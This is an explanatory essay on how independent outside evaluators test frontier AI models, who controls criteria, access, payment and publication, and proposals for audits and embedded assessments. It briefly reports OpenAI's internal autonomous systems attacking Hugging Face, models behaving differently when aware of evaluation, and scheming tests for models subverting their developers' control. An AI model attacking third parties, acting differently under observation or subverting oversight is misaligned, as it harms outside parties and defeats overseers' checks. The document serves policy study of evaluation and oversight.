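# The independence of outside AI evaluators, and who writes the rules for testing AI

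## How outside testing of AI works, and where a conflict of interest can enter

In outside testing of artificial intelligence, people who do not work for an AI model's developer examine the model or the developer itself. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model, and it also runs its own tests. Much of the outside testing happens in the last weeks before a release. Testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and for signs that a model deceives its users or resists control.

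Developers also set most of the terms on which outsiders work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or assessors that companies select. This slightly overstates the case, because government institutes also test models, though mostly with the companies' permission. People disagree about whether testing on these terms is independent in any useful sense, and about who else could hold the powers that developers now hold.

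### Terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or cannot do because a safeguard stops it. An audit checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, so it can cover matters that no test of the model would reveal, such as who in the company approves a release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of frontier developers (the companies with the most capable models) need deep access to non-public information, because public material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

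An evaluation guideline sets out what to test, how to test it and what result is acceptable. Most large developers cover part of this in their own safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does at each threshold.

The labels first-, second- and third-party come from product certification. A developer that tests its own model is doing first-party testing. Second-party testing comes from someone with a stake in the product, such as a customer or an investor. For example, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, and its red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent several weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 (*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*). Third-party testing comes from a person or body outside the developer. Most writing on AI counts even a consultancy that the developer picked and pays as a third party,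 so the label doesn't show how independent the tester is.

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that a reasonable outsider would expect to bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not the bias occurs. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company whose AI they are testing has a conflict even if every number in the report is right.

### The bodies involved

Four private evaluators appear often. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' assessments of their own risks. Apollo Research looks for scheming. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the goal as finding out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour in areas such as child safety and manipulation, and builds tools for this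 work. SecureBio tests what models know about biology and whether that knowledge could help someone cause an outbreak.

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, advocates private auditing; its executive director, Miles Brundage, is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, is made up of developers and publishes guidance on how they can implement their safety frameworks.

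The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has the longest record of any public body. It has built up a testing team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, the subject of the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

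### One test from start to finish

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI was about to release. METR used its own Time Horizon suite, a set of software jobs, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. The score is the length of job that the model completes half the time. There is no passing score, and OpenAI decides how to act on the result under its own safety framework.

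Before any of this could start, OpenAI had to give the testers access to the model. METR (2026) reports that its staff queried the model through an API, which lets outside software use a model without holding a copy of it. They got the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests the usual guardrails were off. They could read the raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR report on risk.

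METR did the work under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the write-up. METR disclosed this in a "note on independence" at the top of its post, and a few lines later described the work as an independent external evaluation. The post is dated 26 June. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that the US government cleared the model the same day under a voluntary scheme, and that it went live on 9 July.

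The testing schedule varies by model. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. It found that the model beat every human expert's score on its fixed-question tests, while the results on longer, agent-style tasks were strong but less conclusive.

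### The five control points

Whoever writes the criteria, chooses the evaluator, pays for the test, grants access or decides on publication can shape an outside test like this one. A conflict of interest can enter at any of these five points.

Developers control most of the criteria because they set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. A company with a launch date has an obvious reason to choose a threshold its model will meet. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports a keynote from that year in which Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside evaluators now write more of the tests, but control over the thresholds has shifted much less. METR brings its own tasks, and SecureBio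 keeps part of its question set private, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for it.

The developer normally chooses the evaluator too, and can have a say in which individuals take part. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who joins the six-week pilot that began this month, and it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Developers have good reasons to vet people who will see unreleased models. But a company that can choose its evaluator can also look for a lenient one, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to prevent that.

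Payment is the least settled of the five. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Philanthropy funds some of the work elsewhere, but Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes that money as unpredictable and too small to support the field. Taxpayers fund the government institutes.

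Almost everywhere, the developer decides how much access outside testers get. Transluce can ask for more as its pilot goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Governments have run into the same limit. After a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complained that this left the public with only OpenAI's word. The EU is the main exception. Its AI Act gives the Commission access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April would specify that this includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and every level of access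 that a company gives its own employees.

Developers usually have a right to see the draft of an outside evaluation and remove material from it before publication. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that the details could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. SecureBio has a stricter rule that developers may not redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. Developers can also publish outside results in their own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, has sections on tests by AISI and Apollo Research.

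An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill for future access has a reason to be tactful even if it never takes a fee. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators acknowledged that they had tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. They also said they stood by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them.

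### Two distinctions about independence

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the evaluator reaches the conclusion the evidence supports, whoever it hurts. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider could reasonably believe, from the visible arrangements, that the evaluator is independent. METR might well have published exactly the same things about GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI's lawyers had not been involved, but readers cannot check. Rules on conflicts of interest mostly address appearance because nobody can inspect an evaluator's state of mind.

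An independent tester is also different from an independent standard. An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still measure the model against the developer's own threshold, and a company could grade itself against a standard that a public body wrote. Transluce's pilot is a mixed case, in which outsiders will judge the scope and quality of alignment tests that OpenAI designed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating an approach the company has already chosen. Even AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the conditions under which evaluators work and sets no pass mark for a model.

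### From the NTIA report to the pledges of September 2026

*Independent Evaluations* (2024) is part of a longer report on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The agency saw value in self-assessment because a company already has the relevant material, and internal testing was then more mature than external testing. Self-assessment can also improve how a company manages risk, but only to the extent that managers care about the results.

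NTIA countered that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and that they often keep their findings private. Requiring them to publish might backfire by giving them a reason to look less hard for problems. The agency concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough and that other fields had found independent checks necessary. It quoted a comment from the IEEE, an engineers' association, that letting developers certify their own software "is a clear conflict of interest".

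NTIA acknowledged obstacles to auditing, including the need for criteria for both audits and auditors. Where no consensus standard exists, the auditor must weigh many factors, and readers can understand the audit only if the auditor discloses its scope and method. One commenter thought that if auditors were to face liability for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions.

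Evaluators began to address the lack of standards in December 2025, when they founded the AI Evaluator Forum and published AEF-1. AISI reported that in July 2026 a network of public institutes, including those of the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first joint guidance on good practice. The same month Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September.

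AI companies made larger promises in September 2026. Anthropic committed to embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His pledge followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Companies also signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

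On 18 September Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. NTIA had identified much the same gap two and a half years earlier. Also on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. The letter set out conditions including that developers should not own or govern the evaluators they host and that no payment should depend on the findings.

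AI companies have been uneven in delivering employee-like access to outside evaluators. Anthropic started giving a METR team such access in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the AI company Goodfire as assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

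### Four answers to who should hold these powers

The Frontier Model Forum describes an approach in which developers lead the testing and bring in outsiders where appropriate to confirm results, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose developing a profession of private auditors who are free of commercial and political influence and work to common standards. Supporters of public testing want authorities to examine models themselves and use legal powers of access to supervise developers. Others propose that governments license private verifiers, which they call independent verification organizations, or propose relying on insurers, who lose money when a model they cover does harm.

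## The case for testing led by developers

Large AI developers accept a role for outside evaluators. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, wrote in an August 2025 report on third-party assessments that these "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes".

### What developers have that outsiders lack

The Forum's first reason is that internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", which outsiders need a lot of help to match. Even to repeat a developer's test, outsiders may need a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum admits that this is often hard to arrange.

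Some tests also need equipment that few outsiders have. OpenAI gives an example in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. Its staff therefore retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Repeating that work would have taken infrastructure and skills that are rare outside the major labs, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the procedure. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

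This is a good example for the developers' side, because the outsiders improved a test that they probably couldn't have run themselves. But they still relied on OpenAI to run it correctly. The Forum acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch mistakes that emerge only during testing.

Developers can also test a model throughout its training and act on what they find. An outside evaluator can publish a worrying result but can't stop a training run or repair a safeguard. In a post on pacing its model development, OpenAI wrote that it was applying safeguards earlier in training and had paused reinforcement learning, a training method that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller-scale work continued.

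Secrecy is another argument for testing led by developers. A thorough test can expose training data, model weights or details of a safeguard that would help someone get around it. The Forum therefore wants outsiders to receive "only the minimum information necessary". The worry is reasonable, though how much outside testing weakens security is a question for later. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, agree that evaluators who work inside a company are likely to come across more sensitive information, sometimes by accident. They would manage this by supervising the evaluators, limiting what evaluators can take off the premises and restricting where they can work afterwards. They also argue that a company can protect its systems better when outsiders use them on site than when outsiders connect remotely. If they are right, secrecy is more a reason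 to control how outsiders work than to keep them out.

I find the argument from knowledge the strongest of these, but it supports less than it first seems to.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, although Anthropic's engineers presumably understood the system far better than a visitor could. The Forum itself writes that repeating a developer's tests "often reveals subtle but important issues", including errors in the original work. Developers' knowledge is a good reason for them to do most of the testing, but it doesn't mean they will notice their own mistakes.

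### The Frontier Model Forum's division of labour

The Forum describes a two-stage process that internal teams carry out. In the capability assessment, they check whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon. If it has, they move on to the mitigation assessment, in which the company adds safeguards, tests how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

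Outsiders can support either stage, and the Forum lists three purposes they could serve. One is confirmation, which means checking the developer's own work, such as by re-running a test, reviewing its design or examining the reasoning that leads from the results to a claim of safety. For example, a company might use questions about laboratory protocols to judge whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. An outside biologist could check whether those questions cover the steps that actually stop people from making one.

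For robustness, outsiders use their own methods. The Forum's examples include METR's tests of autonomous AI research, Apollo Research's tests for scheming, and attempts to break a model's safeguards. This is the closest of the three to what most people would call an independent test. But the Forum says a company's own employees could do some of the work if they were sufficiently independent of the teams running the main assessments.

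Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff. A company without virologists might hire some to design a test for internal use. This can make the testing much better, but it isn't a check on the developer, and the Forum doesn't present it as one. Goodfire's work as one of OpenAI's embedded assessors seems closest to supplementation. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work.

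The developer decides which of these purposes an outsider will serve, and when. According to the Forum, companies bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The companies consider how close the model is to a threshold, how they will deploy it and what expertise they already have. The Forum thinks a targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold.

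A company learns how close its model is to a threshold mainly from its own capability assessment. If that assessment badly underestimates the model, the company will also conclude that it needs little outside checking. The Forum suggests re-running tests whose results are surprising or fall just short of a threshold, which would catch some errors, but not a flawed test that gave a comfortably low score.

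### "As appropriate"

The developers' safety frameworks leave them similar discretion. Charnock and colleagues collected the relevant clauses. Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind includes external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate".

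Under any of these clauses, a company could release a model without an outside test and still be following its framework, if it judged a test inappropriate or infeasible. Whether a test is feasible depends partly on a schedule that the company controls. If OpenAI left three days between finishing a model and releasing it, a two-week test would not be feasible.

In its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that it reports outsiders' findings "where possible and relevant". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under Californian and EU law, applies to released models. It applies only "in some cases" to models used internally, where the risk is that a model might get around oversight.

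Developers have a fair defence of this wording. The Forum points out that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. A company that promised an outside test for every risk might have to break the promise or hire someone unqualified. It could still limit its own discretion, for example by promising to publish its reasons whenever it went without an outside test. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend that a developer grant an embedded evaluator's requests for access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator the reason.

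Legislation has also started to narrow this discretion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. It also requires them to publish their approach to using third parties in risk assessment, although a developer could presumably still write that it will use them "as appropriate".

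### What OpenAI offered in September 2026

OpenAI made a more detailed offer on 22 September 2026, when it published its priorities and principles for third-party assessments. Pires (2026), in *OpenAI defende avaliações independentes da segurança da IA*, quotes the company as saying that frontier labs have an enormous responsibility for training, evaluating and deploying models safely, and that outside assessments are essential to balance that responsibility and hold the labs accountable. This is a stronger endorsement of outsiders than anything in the Forum's report.

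Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, wrote the document. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that it names four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. Much of it relies on the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. A safety case consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence, and the company has to state its assumptions and any remaining risk.

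OpenAI wants outsiders to examine these safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and public release. They would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case. They would also look for training methods that reward a model for deception. Another area is the safeguards themselves, which assessors would attack with partial knowledge of how they work. (OpenAI had already given advice on designing valid tests in May, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).)

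Of the five control points, OpenAI offered the most on access. Outsiders would now see evidence from training and internal use, but OpenAI still decides what each of them gets. In the pilots it announced in November, METR can set its own priorities for studying misaligned behaviour, within a single training run and on agreed terms of access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond those it has already approved.

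OpenAI also gave up some control over publication. Contract excerpts it released in November 2025 required outsiders to get its written approval before publishing anything. Under the September principles, developers get time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions. Apollo Research's terms for its pilot rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. That is a large exception, because the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were internal. The full findings will go to OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee but not to the public.

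OpenAI kept more of its power over the other control points. It writes the safety cases, so it chooses the claims that outsiders will judge, although they can decide for themselves whether the evidence supports those claims. It also selected the four assessors. Its 2025 terms already offered to pay every assessor and barred payments that depended on the results. Some assessors decline the money.

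None of this settles what happens when an assessor finds that a safety case fails. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions about development. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI still decides whether to train or release a model.

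### Reputation, customers and lawsuits

Defenders of developer-led testing can argue that developers already have good reasons to test honestly. A company whose model causes serious harm can expect lawsuits and bad publicity. Businesses that have built products on the model may move to a competitor, especially if the company's safety claims turn out to be false. Finding a fault is usually much cheaper before release than after. On this view, an outside inspector adds cost and delay to something the company would do anyway.

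This argument works well for faults that customers quickly notice. If a coding agent keeps deleting people's files, its developer will hear about it within days and lose business until it fixes the problem. The argument is weaker for dangers that are rare or hard to trace to a particular model. A developer's reputation also suffers only if people learn about a fault, and the developer controls much of what they can find out.

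Charnock and colleagues note that developers may worry that embedded evaluators will uncover improprieties that create legal or reputational risks. That worry gives a company a reason to test carefully, but also a reason to keep outsiders away from the results.

The more direct objection is that a company racing to release a model bears only part of the harm it might cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $200 billion is deciding whether to delay a release for more testing. The delay would cost it $500 million and reduce the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.1 percentage points. For society, the delay is worth $1 billion on average, so the company should wait. But the company can't lose more than the $200 billion it is worth, so the delay is worth at most $200 million to its owners. They do better by releasing the model now, even if the courts work perfectly and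 everyone is honest. Competition makes this worse, because a delay costs more when a rival is about to release something similar.

The attack on Hugging Face, which began during OpenAI's internal testing, was a small example of harm to someone other than the developer. Afterwards OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate on site for six days, although they couldn't query the model involved. Altman also promised outsiders much deeper access. Concern for its reputation may well have changed the company's behaviour, but only after the damage was done.

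Developer-led testing also depends on employees willing to report bad news. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI show the risks of self-policing. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and writes as an advocate, but the general point is hard to dispute, because an internal tester works for the company whose launch a bad result could delay.

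OpenAI proposes to address racing with rules that bind everyone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and would support state laws until Congress acts. If every competitor had to meet the same requirements, a careful company would lose less ground by taking its time.

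Developers' conduct also counts against the idea that they care only about launch dates. OpenAI paused some of its training despite competition from rivals, and it gave outside assessors access before any law required it. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it credits testing by the American and British government institutes with "concrete improvements" to its systems.

But a company that asks for mandatory rules is conceding that reputation and lawsuits are not enough. Common rules would ease competitive pressure without making any company pay for the full harm it might cause, so each would still gain from reading the requirements leniently. Somebody would have to check how companies interpret the rules, and Lehane's call for regulation leaves open whether that should be the developer.

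## The case for independent private evaluators working to a common standard

Many evaluators want private auditors to do that checking, under rules that apply to the whole profession. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a developer against its own claims and policies, the law, and good practice elsewhere in the industry. The auditors would see secrets and publish only their conclusions. Companies already show confidential accounts to financial auditors and unreleased products to testing laboratories on similar terms.

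An auditor who works with several developers can learn things that no single developer knows, and can tell the others about a safeguard that worked well at one company. Customers such as hospitals and banks can rely on audits instead of testing every model themselves. Without audits, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of this work. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new kinds of models. They also don't want governments, which already make and enforce the law, to hold too much power over AI by doing most of the auditing as well. But they think a purely private system would also fail. In their plan, public authorities would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, supervise the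 auditors and punish negligent work.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Suppose auditors test a company's chatbot and find that it won't help with cyberattacks. They could be right about the chatbot and still give a misleading picture of the company. Its staff may be using a more capable version internally, with fewer restrictions. The company may connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the audit. Someone may use the same model to build an agent that combines harmless-looking steps into a harmful result. And a thief who stole the model's weights could run it without the chatbot's safeguards.

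Brundage and colleagues call mistakes like these abstraction errors, in which the auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. The theft is plausible, since they report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. To avoid abstraction errors, they want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance along with its models and software. Auditors might discover an undisclosed large training run from records of how the company used its computing power, or learn from staff interviews about a habit of cutting corners that appears in no written policy.

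According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model.

Audits under this plan would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues checked these categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The incidents that fell outside them either didn't involve a frontier system or didn't cause very significant harm. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out broader changes to society, such as people losing skills because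 they rely on AI.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how thoroughly the auditors investigated and how much they took on trust. The levels rate the audit rather than the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

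| Level | Time and access | What a reader can conclude | What the auditors could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system, some internal documents and interviews | Standard tests and a review of documents found no glaring problem with that system | Abilities that appear only with sophisticated prompting; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
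| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to model internals, safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | Direct evidence supports the company's claims in the areas that auditors sampled | Problems elsewhere in the company; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The conclusions very probably hold for the whole company | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
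| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, physical checks on hardware | The conclusions hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the lower levels look for mistakes and sloppiness, and assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. If a company secretly trained a second, more dangerous model, an AAL-1 auditor, who relies on the company's own account of its training, would probably never hear of it. An AAL-2 auditor would see some records of computing use, but the company could omit the secret run. At AAL-3, auditors would try to match all of the company's computing power to declared activities, so a large secret run would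 leave a gap. If the company falsified its logs to close that gap, AAL-4 auditors would still have tamper-evident records and checks on the chips themselves. Brundage and colleagues think a US-China agreement on AI safety might eventually need this level of proof.

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought that with enough investment AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027.

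The embedded pilots are partway to AAL-2. Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI has agreed to show them training data, unreleased models and monitoring records. That is more time and access than AAL-1 requires. But the team is studying only whether models work against their developer, while an AAL-2 audit would also cover the company's wider practices.

A conclusion at any level can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse or drop to a lower level when the company changes something important, such as the model or its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

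### Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors"

AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in specialties such as biosecurity. An organisation could earn accreditation through its certified staff and its quality controls. People without a certificate could still do technical work under a lead auditor, and the scheme could train university researchers who already have many of the necessary skills.

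Another body, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), would oversee the auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the firms that audit publicly traded companies in the United States. The AI body would set standards for auditors and inspect their work. It would withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, and fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. It could also ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, to check whether the conclusions match.

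This body would be a private nonprofit, partly so that it could pay more than a government agency and compete with a rich industry for staff. The government would have the final say on its standards. To guard against capture, Brundage and colleagues want it to have several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members.

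The record of financial auditing only partly supports this plan. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts of interest persisted after Sarbanes–Oxley, and that auditors who concentrate on procedure can miss systemic problems. An AI overseer could catch an auditor who skipped steps, but it would have more trouble catching one who followed every step of a poor method, which is a real possibility while audit criteria remain unsettled.

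### The open letter's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 came six days after Altman's pledge. Its signatories set out five minimum conditions because they wanted to define what such promises meant before companies did.

To be independent, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and have no other significant business with the developer. Each company should also host several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

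The letter also covers transparency about methods, findings, access and terms. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies could redact material only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding after an unflattering report. The risk of losing funding is hard to remove while developers pay for evaluations. Under the policy in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), for example, Apollo generally charges clients a market rate but refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. This prevents a client from paying more for a favorable report, but the client can still hire a different evaluator next time.

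The last condition is that evaluators have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. They would not see sensitive data belonging to customers or other third parties.

These conditions are more demanding than what OpenAI has offered so far, but they barely address how safe a model must be. A company could meet all five and still release a dangerous model, although hiding the danger from its board and the public would be much harder.

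### Testing specific safety claims

Apollo Research proposes to make evaluators' conclusions sharper by building each assessment around the developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this to models' attempts to subvert their developers. To continue developing frontier AI safely, a developer should be able to claim with confidence that:

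1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the claim about training, Apollo Research has proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders would study checkpoints from different stages of training, the tasks the model practised on, the behaviour that earned it rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The company's monitoring records are the natural evidence for the claim about internal use.

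Under this design, a developer can clearly fail, because one confirmed attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third claim. Confirming that claim is harder. Clean records support it only if the monitors covered all internal use and could recognise subversion, so the third claim depends on the fourth. Good behaviour in tests has a similar weakness as evidence, because Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight.

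Apollo published its list on 1 October, and in November OpenAI described the pilot using almost the same four claims. An evaluator can apparently get a developer to accept demanding criteria without a law requiring it, although the two organisations had worked together before and may have settled the list jointly. The terms still favour OpenAI in places. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

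### Who has to follow the standard, and who benefits from it

A voluntary standard has no effect on a company that ignores it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and note that pressure from customers won't sway a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling products. They also note that independent assessment is less common in China, which produces many frontier systems. If only careful companies pay for audits, they take on an expense that their rivals avoid.

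Even a willing company can choose which promises to keep. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-level access. He still welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

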